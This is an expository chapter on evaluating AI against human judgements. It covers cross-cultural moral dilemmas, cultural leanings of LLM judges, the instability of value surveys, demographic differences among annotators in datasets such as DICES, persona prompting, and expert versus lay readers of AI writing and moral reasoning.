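The researchers took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, standardised each country's nine scores and grouped countries with similar profiles into three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries. The Eastern cluster includes Japan and Taiwan as well as Islamic countries such as Indonesia and Pakistan. *Self-driving cars learn from us about who to sacrifice in a crash* (Sophos, 2018) describes the Southern cluster as Latin America plus some countries with French influence, including France.

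The scores behind these clusters are standardised relative to other countries, so two countries can land in different clusters even if players in both prefer to spare the young and differ only in how strongly. The players were also whoever visited the website, whereas the World Values Survey uses representative samples. The number of players per country ranged from 101 to 448,125.

Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, put similar dilemmas to 19 language models, ranging from Llama 2 to GPT-4o mini. They wrote 460 scenarios in English, translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate and presented the two groups in each scenario in both orders, for a total of 98,440 prompts. Very few of the models matched human preferences overall, but they found no strong evidence that models did worse in languages with fewer resources.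 That is encouraging, though language is a rough stand-in for country because languages such as Spanish and Arabic are spoken in many countries.

Models trained for safety often avoid a clear answer to such questions, so Jin and colleagues started the answer for them with wording like "the car should save", leaving them only to choose which group. The human players also had to pick a side, so the formats match. But neither result shows how many people or models would have refused to choose by age or status if they could.

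### VOIR DIRE: a rating habit that looked like a cultural leaning

Developers also use LLMs as judges to rate other models' outputs in place of people. They usually validate a judge by checking its agreement with human raters, so they have to choose whose ratings to use. In *Jury Duty*, Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called VOIR DIRE to examine this choice with raters from two countries.

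The benchmark has 626 items, half showing American scenes and half Chinese ones. Each item pairs an image with a question answered on a scale from 1 to 5. The images show food and drink, fashion and people, or architecture and symbols. Every American image has a Chinese counterpart on the same theme, such as a celebratory meal. Lee and colleagues had in mind differences such as attitudes to convenience-store food. Americans tend to associate it with low quality, while people in mainland China see it as a source of fresh, reliable meals.

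Five US raters and five mainland Chinese raters judged every item. Each pool was fairly consistent, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86 for the US raters and 0.74 for the Chinese raters. The correlation between the two pools' ratings was −0.12. Their ratings of the same image differed by 1.77 points on average, and by 2.89 for Chinese food. The pools agreed on which culture each image showed, so failure to recognise the images does not fully explain the difference in ratings.

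Lee and colleagues then collected ratings from six models, three by American developers (Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Llama 4 Scout) and three by Chinese developers (GLM-5, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3-VL-Flash). They used ten versions of the prompt, in English or Chinese, with or without an instruction to answer as an American or a Chinese person. The table gives the average distance, in points on the five-point scale, between the models' ratings and each pool's.

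| Images | Distance from US raters | Distance from Chinese raters |
|---|---|---|
| American | 0.87 | 1.10 |
| Chinese | 1.83 | 0.94 |
| All | 1.37 | 1.03 |

Overall, the models appear to share the Chinese raters' tastes, which is surprising given the earlier findings about WEIRD models. Much of this apparent similarity arises because the models rarely gave low ratings. Only 6% to 16% of a model's ratings were 1s or 2s. On the 213 items that US raters gave a 2 or less, the models gave ratings that low only 10% to 24% of the time.

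A judge that gives every image a 4 can seem to share Chinese raters' tastes even though it has no preferences. If Chinese raters give a dish 4 and US raters give it 2, this judge matches the Chinese raters exactly and is two points away from the US raters. The six models came close to this. On average, US raters scored American images 2.20 points higher than Chinese ones, and Chinese raters scored American images 0.85 points lower, but the models' ratings of the two sets differed by only 0.16 points. The biggest disagreements in VOIR DIRE concern Chinese images that US raters disliked, so a judge that rates everything generously agrees more with the Chinese raters.

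#### What remained after prompting

Lee and colleagues argue that generosity is only part of the explanation. They placed each judge on a scale from −1 (the Chinese raters' consensus) to +1 (the US raters' consensus). On Chinese images, the models averaged −0.35. When told to answer as Americans, they averaged −0.20, still closer to the Chinese consensus, and only Llama 4 Scout crossed the midpoint, reaching +0.13. The language of the prompt made hardly any difference.

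Showing the models five rated examples, one for each point on the scale, made the tilt slightly worse, at −0.40 to −0.44. The models gave more 5s but no more low ratings. It barely mattered whether the example ratings came from US or Chinese raters. American models leaned towards the Chinese raters only about 0.1 points less than Chinese models did.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the models default to one cultural norm even after prompting has partly corrected their use of the scale. The incomplete correction weakens that conclusion. Even with an American persona, the models gave a 1 or 2 to only 22% to 27% of the items that US raters had rated that low, and this underuse of low ratings could explain much of the remaining tilt toward one norm.

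Lee and colleagues also point out that the closest any model came to US raters on Chinese images was 1.26 points, while the closest any came to Chinese raters on American images was 0.96 points. But the two pools of raters were further apart on Chinese images (2.16 points) than on American ones (1.38 points). Relative to those gaps, the models came closer to the US raters (58% of the gap) than to the Chinese raters (70%). A better test would use two equally large sets of images, one that US raters like and Chinese raters dislike and one that shows the reverse, with the same gap between the pools in each.

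#### How far the results reach

Ten raters cannot represent the United States and China, no matter how well the raters in each pool agreed with one another. All ten were 24 to 30 years old, were recruited through social media groups affiliated with universities, and knew both cultures well. Lee and colleagues expect that this familiarity narrowed the gap between the pools.

An AI image generator produced all the pictures, which kept lighting and composition similar within each pair. But generated images may differ from real ones in ways that affect ratings, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test with 60 photographs. The pools still disagreed, with a correlation of 0.06, the same as for the generated versions of those images. However, the models' lean towards Chinese raters on Chinese images shrank from 0.44 to 0.18 points.

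Finally, Lee and colleagues meant the items to divide the pools, so they discarded candidates on which everyone was likely to agree, such as a dark suit for a law firm or a cup of instant noodles. The −0.12 therefore doesn't estimate how often Americans and Chinese people disagree about food or clothes. Even the direction of the models' apparent leaning depends on which pool was more generous about the remaining items.

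The benchmark does support a more modest recommendation to report a judge's agreement with each pool separately. A single figure for agreement with "humans" would have hidden that, on Chinese images, the models were almost twice as far from one pool as from the other.

### Do these tests measure anything stable?

An evaluator who calls a model "American" or "Chinese" based on its survey answers assumes that it would answer much the same way if the survey looked slightly different. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested that assumption on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They changed only the presentation of 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, either reversing the order of the options or asking for the full text of an answer instead of its number.

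All five models changed some of their answers when the format changed. Khan and colleagues compared the size of these changes with the differences between countries, which had a standard deviation of 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The format often had a larger effect, so reordering the options could shift a model's answers by more than the typical difference between two countries.

Asking about values indirectly did not produce stable answers. When models compared job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone, the models' preferences changed with the rating scale and the role they were assigned. They changed most when the models had to explain their reasoning before giving a rating.

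Mazeika and colleagues reported that GPT-4o valued lives differently depending on nationality, based on questions that forced it to choose between people in two countries. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for 11 countries with a rating scale. GPT-4o again favoured some countries when the scale had no neutral option, but it chose "no preference" every time once a neutral option was available. A ranking that disappears when the model may decline to rank people is weak evidence of a firm preference, and the same doubt applies to the forced choices in the trolley problems. The result does not prove that GPT-4o is impartial, since a bias might still show when it has to act.

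Khan and colleagues also tested whether models can imitate a country when prompted to. With a prompt from earlier research, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as different countries' answers were from one another. An optimised prompt reduced this ratio to 1.94. They conclude that people in another country are a better guide to a country's opinions than a model told to imitate it. The ratios probably overstate the failure, because a model that picks one option per question can't match a national average that lies between two options. Any individual citizen would look like an outlier for the same reason. The drop from 6.14 to 1.94 also shows that a poor imitation may be partly due to the prompt.

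The language of the test also affects the result. Anthropic's *Claude's values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 309,815 conversations with three Claude models in 20 languages, allowing for differences in what users asked about and which values they expressed. Claude's replies put the most weight on warmth in Hindi and Arabic, and on rigour in English and Russian. Anthropic did not compare the replies with what speakers of those languages value, so the differences could reflect either appropriate adaptation to local norms or uneven training. In either case, testing a model only in English does not measure how it treats people who write in Hindi.

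A model that gives the same middle-of-the-scale answer for every country can appear aligned with a country whose average happens to be near the middle. Suppose three countries average 20, 50 and 90 on a 100-point measure of individualism, and a model answers 50 whichever country it is asked about. It matches the second country exactly and misses the others by 30 and 40 points. Ranking the countries by distance would make the model look most aligned with the second, even though its answers don't distinguish between the three. Evaluators can check for this by measuring whether the model's answers rise and fall with the human averages across countries, as well as how close they are.

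Khan and colleagues see some value in cultural tests. They recommend that researchers register their methods before seeing the results, so that they can't pick the format that gives the most striking results, and that others try to overturn the findings. At a minimum, a claim about a model's culture should hold up when the options change order, a neutral option is available and the questions are in the language of the people concerned.

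### When matching a country conflicts with human rights

Even if the tests were reliable and a developer could make a model match any country's opinions, in some cases it should not want to. One World Values Survey question asks whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife. Zhou and colleagues report that 91% of people in New Zealand answered "never", compared with 23% in Tajikistan, where the majority chose an answer between "never" and "always". A model whose advice followed the majority view in Tajikistan would match its reference population, but it would also help to excuse violence.

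Zhou and colleagues tested whether models that are less WEIRD violate human rights more often. They asked five models questions from the World Values Survey, then used three LLM judges to assess whether each answer violated any article of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or of three regional charters. An answer counted as a violation if at least two judges classified it as one. For example, the judges flagged a model's agreement that a man who cannot father children is not a real man. The table compares the models' closeness to Western countries, measured by a rank correlation, with their violation rates under the Universal Declaration and under the declaration of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN).

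| Model | Closeness to Western countries | Violations, Universal Declaration | Violations, ASEAN declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.28 | 13.9% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.25 | 11.9% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3 | 0.23 | 14.7% | 15.8% |
| Qwen | 0.14 | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 15.6% | 14.2% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that BLOOM and Qwen, the least WEIRD models, were 2% to 4% more likely to violate human rights. That holds in comparison with GPT-4. But GPT-3.5, which was closer to Western countries than GPT-4 was, practically tied with Qwen under the Universal Declaration and had the most violations of any model under the ASEAN declaration. With only five models compared, GPT-4's good result could easily be due to better safety training rather than its cultural leaning.

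The judges add further uncertainty. They agreed with the final human verdict on 91% of a sample of 150 answers, so their errors could be larger than the differences between models. Three of the five models also served as judges. Some "violations" described what happens without endorsing it. For example, GPT-4 and BLOOM each got one for saying that opposition candidates are "fairly often" prevented from running in elections.

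The conflict appears in people's survey answers, so it is real even if the trend among models is not. It also arises in the West. In 2017, a German government commission on automated driving ruled that cars must not distinguish between potential victims by personal features such as age. Players of the Moral Machine around the world strongly preferred to spare the young, so a car that followed the majority of players would break the German rule.

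Zhou and colleagues suggest training models on written principles that include human rights, though they expect this to resolve the tension only in part. The right answer also depends on whether the user is asking what people believe or what is acceptable. A researcher who asks how people in Tajikistan answered the question about wife-beating should get the survey result. A woman there who asks whether her husband may hit her needs an answer that protects her, which would also agree with the 23% of respondents in her country who said "never".

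## Checking whether social groups explain the disagreement

Disagreement within a country may correlate with age, religion, politics or education. Suppose six of the ten subscribers find the comment offensive and the four who don't are all men. The people running the site would probably want to know that before they let the majority decide.

To check whether social groups explain the disagreement, researchers need disaggregated labels and some facts about each rater, usually from a survey. They sort the raters into groups, compute a soft label for each group and compare the results. If 70 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men call a comment offensive, the pooled figure of 60% does not show the gap of 20 percentage points between the groups.

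The gap shows that these women and men differed on average. It doesn't show that gender was the reason, because the women may also have been younger or more liberal than the men. We also can't infer from it what a particular woman thinks, since 30 of the 100 women did not find the comment offensive.

Two groups can also rate an item differently and still have the same average. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives the example of a Reddit comment about men who pass laws on women's bodies. Four men and four women gave it the same average rating on a five-point scale of offensiveness. The men all chose the second or third point, while two of the women chose "not offensive at all", one chose the third point and one chose "very offensive".

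### Beliefs, identities and toxicity labels

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 social media posts. Five posts were anti-Black, five were in African American English and five contained swearwords. The raters also answered questions about themselves and their attitudes, such as how much harm they thought hate speech does.

Raters' beliefs predicted their ratings of the anti-Black posts much better than their race did. The more a rater endorsed racist beliefs, the less offensive they found these posts (a correlation of −0.51). Black raters rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 on average and white raters 3.59, a gap of 0.30 standard deviations (Cohen's d). In this pool, where 13% of raters were Black, race accounts for only about 1% of the variation between raters, compared with about 26% for racist beliefs.

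This may be partly because the belief questions resemble the rating task. The scale measured denial of racial inequality, and one of the posts claimed that anti-Black racism isn't a big deal. A rater who agrees with a post is unlikely to call it offensive.

The direction of a group difference also depends on the content. Conservatives found the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did, but in a second study, with 173 raters and 571 posts, conservatives found posts in African American English more offensive. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), which covers posts about US elections, raters further to the right were slightly more likely to label content as hate speech. Adding conservatives to a rater pool therefore doesn't make its labels uniformly stricter or more lenient.

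### DICES: safety ratings from a balanced pool

Most labelling projects use three to five raters per item, too few to compare groups on any single item. *DICES Dataset* (Diversity In Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety; Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) has far more. It contains conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. In one part, 60 to 70 raters from the United States and India judged each of 990 conversations. In the other, 123 US raters each judged all 350 conversations.

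For the 350 conversations, the researchers aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, formed by crossing three age groups with four ethnic groups. Each rater answered 16 questions about possible harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. A single "yes" made the rater's overall verdict "unsafe".

Aroyo and colleagues then removed 19 raters for poor work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label. Fourteen of the 19 were men, which left 57 women and 47 men in a pool that had been almost evenly split. Researchers who recruit a balanced pool should check that it is still balanced after quality control.

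*Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2023) analysed both parts of DICES. In one conversation, a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot cheerfully promises to wait. 36% of the 25 white raters called the conversation unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters.

Across all the conversations, however, ethnicity and gender had clear effects only in combination once the analysis held the other traits constant. East Asian women were less likely than white men to rate a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely than white raters to see a problem. With these combined, or intersectional, effects included, raters' traits and the round of data collection explained 29.7% of the variation, up only slightly from 28.1%.

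A gap between groups on one conversation can disappear from the average because gaps in opposite directions on different topics cancel out. Among the political images used in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, women gave more favourable ratings than men on 76% of the images about guns, while men gave the more favourable ratings on 78% of the images about LGBTQ+ topics. An overall comparison of women with men would miss most of these differences.

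Other datasets also suggest that identity matters for some content. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) links polarised toxicity labels to raters' ethnicity in all but one of the datasets it tests. Xu and Jurgens point out that group effects are less consistent on tasks with less social content, such as judging whether two words are similar.

### How little a group says about a person

Two groups can differ on average and still overlap almost entirely. The invented ratings below differ by about the same amount as those of Sap and colleagues' Black and white raters, with a Cohen's d of 0.30.

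| Rating of a post | Group X (100 raters) | Group Y (100 raters) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (not offensive) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 34 | 26 | 26 |
| 4 | 36 | 40 | 36 |
| 5 (very offensive) | 18 | 27 | 18 |
| Average rating or total overlap | 3.58 | 3.86 | 87 |

We could pair 87 of the 100 people in X with someone in Y who gave the same rating. If we picked one person from each group at random, the person from Y would give the higher rating only 44% of the time.

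A gap this small can still change a gold label. If a rating of 4 or 5 counts as "offensive", 54% of X and 67% of Y rated the post offensive. On a slightly milder post the shares might be 45% and 58%, so the majority label would be "offensive" in Y but not in X.

The ecological fallacy is inferring what an individual thinks from a group's average. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023), in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, tested whether group membership helps to predict individual labels, using toxicity labels from 5,002 US raters. They started with a model that had a separate component for each rater, which learned that person's habits, and then added a component for each social group, such as women or people aged 25 to 34. As a control, they randomly shuffled raters between groups, keeping each group's size unchanged.

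The model did no better with real social groups than with shuffled ones. For female raters, it scored 62.25 out of 100 with real groups, 62.41 with shuffled groups and 62.23 with no groups. None of the differences for gender, age, education or sexual orientation was statistically significant. But the model already had each rater's earlier labels, so the result only shows that social groups add little information beyond those labels.

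In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3 model on five datasets, including DICES, with 2,614 raters in total. They gave the model each rater's age, gender, race and education, then tested it on raters whose labels were not in the training data. Its predictions were hardly better than those of a model given only the text.

The four traits did help with raters who had appeared in the training data, but mainly those with a unique combination of traits. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman in her early forties with a college degree, her profile identifies her, so the model can learn her rating habits without learning anything about Hispanic women in general.

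#### Why studies of the same data disagree

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, examined raters' traits, alone and in combination, in four datasets of harmful language. In POPQUORN, a set of Reddit comments, no trait had a reliable effect by itself, although an earlier analysis of the same data had found differences by age and gender. Maurer and colleagues suggest that their result may differ because they allowed for some raters being stricter than others.

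POPQUORN contains about 13,000 labels from 262 raters, or roughly 50 each. An analysis that treats every label as independent can count a few strict women as hundreds of pieces of evidence that women are strict. In the extreme case, where each rater's habits determine all 50 of their labels, the margin of error would be about seven times too small (√50 ≈ 7).

In a second dataset, on hate speech, no single trait had a reliable effect either, but a combination of age and politics did. Older raters gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives, and higher ratings among liberals. Comparing all older raters with all younger ones would largely hide both differences.

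Maurer and colleagues also split the 4,309 raters of a third dataset into two halves with similar backgrounds, and only about half of the effects appeared in both. Their method pushes small, uncertain effects towards zero, so failing to find an effect is weak evidence that none exists. Even so, an effect found in only one half is a poor basis for a claim about a whole social group.

The group effects in Sap and colleagues' study are compatible with the weak predictions in Orlikowski and colleagues'. A group can react differently to content that concerns it even when most variation between people comes from things a demographic form doesn't record. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) argues that demographic categories are coarse stand-ins for what people know and have lived through, and that recording someone's category does not ensure that they draw on that experience when they label a text.

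### Scoring a model against US groups

Evaluators can still ask which groups' answers a model comes closest to. The best-known test is OpinionQA, which Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). It works like GlobalOpinionQA, but with questions from US opinion surveys, the answers of US social groups and a different measure of distance:

score = 1 − earth mover's distance / (number of options − 1)

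The earth mover's distance is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one set of shares into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the scale. A score of 1 means the two sets are identical, and 0 means they are at opposite ends of the scale. Unlike the Jensen–Shannon distance, it treats confusing "very" with "somewhat" as a smaller error than confusing "very" with "not at all".

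Occhipinti and colleagues apply the same score to raters' labels. For the Reddit comment about women's bodies, they told a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to answer as a man. We calculate the distance by adding up the shares from the bottom of the scale and comparing the running totals at each point.

| Share of answers up to this point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model answering as a man | 12% | 58% | 86% | 99% |
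| The four men | 0% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Difference | 12 | 8 | 14 | 1 |

The differences add up to 35 percentage points, or 0.35. Dividing 0.35 by 4 and subtracting the result from 1 gives a score of 0.91. With only four men, one changed answer could change the score noticeably, so a single item is weak evidence.

Occhipinti and colleagues scored how closely 23 models from five families, including Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, matched human ratings of the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails and the intimacy of tweets. The initial prompts didn't specify who was answering. Most models matched white raters best, and nearly all matched college-educated raters best, while gender made almost no difference. For instruction-tuned models, which are further trained to follow users' requests, the average score was 0.047 higher for white than for Black raters. This difference is equivalent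 to moving about 19% of the probability by one step on the rating scale.

These are open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, so the gaps may differ in size for the leading commercial systems. But Occhipinti and colleagues cite an earlier study of two proprietary models, which were also furthest from Black raters.

### Asking a model to answer as a member of a group

Occhipinti and colleagues tested whether telling a model whose view to take, with profiles such as "Black" or "woman", would correct default answers that favour some groups. In the instruction-tuned models, the average effect was close to zero because gains for some groups offset losses for others. Telling these models to answer as a Black person made their answers less like those of Black raters. On offensiveness, the score fell by 0.074 for Black raters, 0.035 for women, and 0.087 for Black women, the largest drop.

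The profiles mostly raised the models' ratings, whichever group they named. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far each group's actual average offensiveness rating was from the overall average and how far the profile moved the models' ratings.

| Group | Raters' actual difference | Change in instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |
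| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |

Women rated the offensiveness of comments almost exactly as the whole pool did, but the models gave higher offensiveness ratings when given a woman's profile. Adding a profile also raised the models' politeness ratings for emails, which often brought them closer to people's ratings because the models had started out too low. Closer agreement after adding a profile therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned the group's view.

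Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that profiles improve fit for majority groups and worsen it for minorities. This describes the results better for race and gender than for education, where fit improved for people with a high-school education or less and worsened for those with graduate degrees. Larger models responded no better to profiles than smaller ones. Models without instruction tuning improved for every group, so instruction tuning is a likely source of the problem.

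Wang and colleagues (2025) warn that models can misportray groups and also flatten them, by giving answers that are more alike than those of real members. The Reddit comment is an example of flattening. The four women's answers ranged from one end of the scale to the other, but the Llama model, told to answer as a woman, gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84%. The model is therefore a poor substitute for asking women when a developer needs their judgements.

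### When to report results by group

A reasonable rule is to report a group's results separately if two conditions hold. The researchers chose the group before seeing the labels, because the claim or the content concerns it, and they have enough raters from it to detect a gap that would matter. The news site should plan to compare the people a comment insults with everyone else, but it has no similar reason to compare left-handed and right-handed subscribers. An unexpected gap is worth mentioning as something to test on new raters.

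"Enough" refers to the number of people, because collecting more labels from the same people doesn't make them more typical of their group. The table gives the approximate 95% margin of error for the gap between two groups of equal size when opinion in each is evenly split.

| Raters per group | Margin of error for the gap |
|---|---|
| 10 | ±44 percentage points |
| 25 | ±28 points |
| 100 | ±14 points |
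| 400 | ±7 points |

Even in DICES, with its unusually large pool of raters, the gap between Black and white raters on the lynching conversation could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 60 points.

Researchers can also check whether a gap is stable by splitting each group in half at random and measuring the gap twice. In *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, the two measurements of each image's gap correlated at 0.74 for political party, 0.27 for age and 0.20 for gender. The figure for age is low partly because some age groups had only seven to ten raters per image. The gap on a single image may therefore be informative for party, but it would be mostly noise for age or gender.

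*Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* cites an estimate that detecting an interaction between two traits takes about 16 times as many people as detecting the effect of one. The estimate assumes that the interaction is half as large as the single effect and that its margin of error is twice as wide. Together, these make the interaction four times harder to detect, and the required sample grows with the square of that number.

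Testing many groups also produces false alarms. Five ethnic groups, three age groups and two genders allow 14 pairwise comparisons. If none of the groups really differed and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold would still be 51% (1 − 0.95¹⁴). Comparing two groups on each of 350 conversations would produce about 17 false alarms.

Sap and colleagues dealt with this by stating their main hypotheses in advance and applying a stricter standard, the Holm correction, to the associations they had not predicted. With 14 tests, this correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/14, the next with 0.05/13 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold.

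Merging small groups gives a larger sample, but the merged category may not match any actual group. Homan and colleagues estimated that raters in their "Other" ethnic category were 2.6 times as likely as white raters to give an answer other than "safe". The category had seven members: four Middle Eastern or North African raters, two who had declined to state their ethnicity and one who had chosen "Other". Merging them protected their privacy, but the estimate doesn't describe any particular ethnic group.

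## Choosing between experts and laypeople

Training can divide people as much as nationality or politics does, and experts and laypeople can reach opposite conclusions when they compare AI and human work. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared writers from leading US creative-writing programmes with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The writers and models each produced passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Readers saw one human and one AI passage, unlabelled, and chose the one that was better written and the one closer to the author's style.

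The readers were 28 people with creative-writing training and 516 college-educated members of the public. The trained readers strongly favoured the human passages on writing quality (an odds ratio of 0.13, where values below 1 favour the human passages), while the general readers favoured the AI passages (1.82). A developer could truthfully report that its model writes better or worse than people, depending on which readers it asked.

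These odds ratios make the preferences look stronger than they were. Each ratio divides the odds of picking the AI passage by the odds of picking the human one. With only two options, the second is the inverse of the first, so the ratio is the square of the ordinary odds. An odds ratio of 1.82 therefore means odds of about 1.35 to 1 (√1.82), or picking the AI passage 57% of the time. The table converts all the odds ratios this way and adds the kappa within each group.

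| Comparison | Trained readers: odds ratio (share choosing AI) | Kappa | General readers: odds ratio (share choosing AI) | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted AI, style | 0.16 (29%) | 0.58 | 1.06 (51%) | 0.10 |
| Prompted AI, quality | 0.13 (27%) | 0.41 | 1.82 (57%) | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuned AI, style | 8.16 (74%) | 0.54 | 16.65 (80%) | 0.26 |
| Fine-tuned AI, quality | 1.87 (58%) | 0.67 | 5.42 (70%) | 0.12 |

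The trained readers agreed with one another moderately well, but two general readers who judged the quality of the same pair agreed hardly more often than they would by chance. The general readers' slight preference for AI was still real, since 516 people choosing at random would almost never lean that far, but their tastes were very mixed. Chakrabarty and colleagues had expected this variety. However, careless reading would also lower kappa, which can't distinguish it from varied taste.

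### Why fine-tuning changed the experts' verdict

The lower half of the table shows the results after Chakrabarty and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT, training it further on one author's complete works at a time. The trained readers reversed their preference and now favoured the AI passages slightly for quality and clearly for style, although the general readers still favoured AI by a wider margin.

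This seems to be because the trained readers had objected to a recognisable chatbot style. An automatic detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Before fine-tuning, trained readers were much less likely to choose a passage with a high detector score, whereas the score had little effect on general readers' choices. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the reversal to fine-tuning removing quirks such as clichés, but the stylistic features they measured accounted for only 16.4% of the detector score's effect on trained readers, so most of what these readers disliked remains unidentified.

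The 28 trained readers had also written the human passages, though none judged their own. Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, list 27 of them as candidates for a master's degree in creative writing, and all were between 25 and 35. They are promising young writers rather than established critics, and they may have favoured the kind of prose their programmes teach. If so, the bias was too weak to stop them from preferring the fine-tuned model. The AI models date from 2024, so the experiment is better evidence of how readers differ than of how well AI writes now.

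### What each group rewards

Chakrabarty and Dhillon also collected short written reasons for the judges' choices. Lay judges mostly praised flow, organisation and clarity, often saying a passage was easier to follow. The trained judges wrote about narrative voice, characters' inner lives, and how imagery and sentence structure served the meaning.

Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, found a similar divide without relying on readers' explanations. They combined five datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers in total, and measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length and emotional tone. For each reader, they trained a model to use the differences in these features to predict which of two stories the reader would prefer. The features that contributed most to the predictions indicate what mattered to that reader. They then sorted the readers into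 two clusters by these priorities alone, and most experts fell into one cluster and most laypeople into the other.

The lay cluster gave more weight to sentence length and complexity, readability and varied vocabulary. In the dataset where lay readers often preferred AI, the AI texts had longer sentences and a richer vocabulary but still scored as easier to read on a standard formula. The expert cluster gave more weight to the range of themes, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and changes in emotion. The human stories that experts liked were less positive in tone than the AI ones and had looser links between neighbouring sentences.

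Across the datasets, business students preferred the AI text 58% of the time, literature students 23%, and two groups of critics and professional writers 13% and 2%. The human texts also got stronger from group to group, so expertise may not explain the whole difference. The business students compared a small model's film synopses with those of average writers, while the experts who chose AI only 2% of the time compared it with stories from *The New Yorker*. Each reader judged only one dataset, so even the two clusters may partly reflect the texts. The creative-writing experiment is stronger evidence about the effect of expertise because both groups compared the same kinds of passages.

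### When laypeople judge moral expertise

Choosing between experts and laypeople is harder in ethics than in publishing, because many people think some moral judgements are better than others but disagree about who makes the better ones. A publisher can decide for itself whether to please critics or the wider public.

Dillion and colleagues (2025), cited in Zhu and Lazar's *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), found that a language model can rival an expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise. This result covers only how expert the model seems. A fluent, confident answer may seem more expert than a hesitant one that notices a problem the first missed.

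In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compared six language models with 22 laypeople on five skills, using 12 moral scenarios from earlier research. Both groups identified the morally relevant features, weighed them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and said what else they would want to know. Another 590 laypeople then compared pairs of responses on each skill. GPT-4o's responses did significantly better than the human ones on four of the five skills, and no model's did significantly worse on any.

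Kilov and colleagues suspected that these scenarios were too tidy, since their original writers had already removed everything irrelevant. The scenarios might also have been in the models' training data. For a second experiment, they prepared 12 unpublished scenarios that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant details. This time Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 were significantly worse than laypeople at identifying the morally relevant facts.

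The differences were modest. The researchers estimated each contestant's strength from the pairwise comparisons, and Claude's result of −0.35 implies that it would beat the lay response about 41% of the time. Part of the reversal might also come from a change in participants, because a new group of 22 people wrote the lay responses and most of the new judges lived in the UK instead of North America.

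The second experiment also included responses from professional moral philosophers, which the judges rated no better than the laypeople's on any skill. Kilov and colleagues take this to suggest that the laypeople reasoned about as well as the philosophers. There are two reasons for doubt:

- **The judges were laypeople.** If moral expertise includes noticing considerations that most people overlook, most people may not give credit for it. Eight or nine people judged each comparison on average, and about 73% of them sided with the majority, where coin flips would give about 64%.
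- **The researchers picked the best human responses.** They chose from five or six lay responses per scenario on average, but from only three by philosophers. This gave the laypeople more chances to produce an outstanding one.

Asking philosophers to judge would remove the first problem, but they might reward the style of argument they were taught, as the creative-writing students may have done.

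### Do ethicists' judgements deserve more weight?

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone is a moral expert. Those who think ethicists' judgements deserve more weight point to ethicists' training and the time they spend on moral questions. An ethicist knows the standard arguments and their flaws, and can spot when a principle that sounds right in one case would have terrible results in another. The claim doesn't require ethicists to behave better than other people, since a person can judge correctly that lying is wrong and still lie.

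A common objection to treating ethicists as experts is that nobody can independently verify their expertise. We trust a dermatologist partly because a biopsy can show who was right, but no laboratory test shows whether a lie was permissible. Other philosophers award ethicists' degrees and accept their papers, so a shared mistake could survive indefinitely. Defenders can reply that some parts of the skill are testable even when the right answer is unknown. We can check whether an ethicist's verdict changes when someone alters an irrelevant detail, or whether the conclusion follows from the reasons given.

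Ethicists also disagree with one another about basic principles. A utilitarian judges an act by its consequences for everyone's welfare, while a Kantian may reject a lie even when it would make everyone happier. An evaluator who defers to ethicists on such a case still has to choose which ones. This is less of a problem when the ethicists are judging a response's reasoning rather than its verdict, because people who reach opposite verdicts can agree that an argument is bad or that a response has ignored someone's interests.

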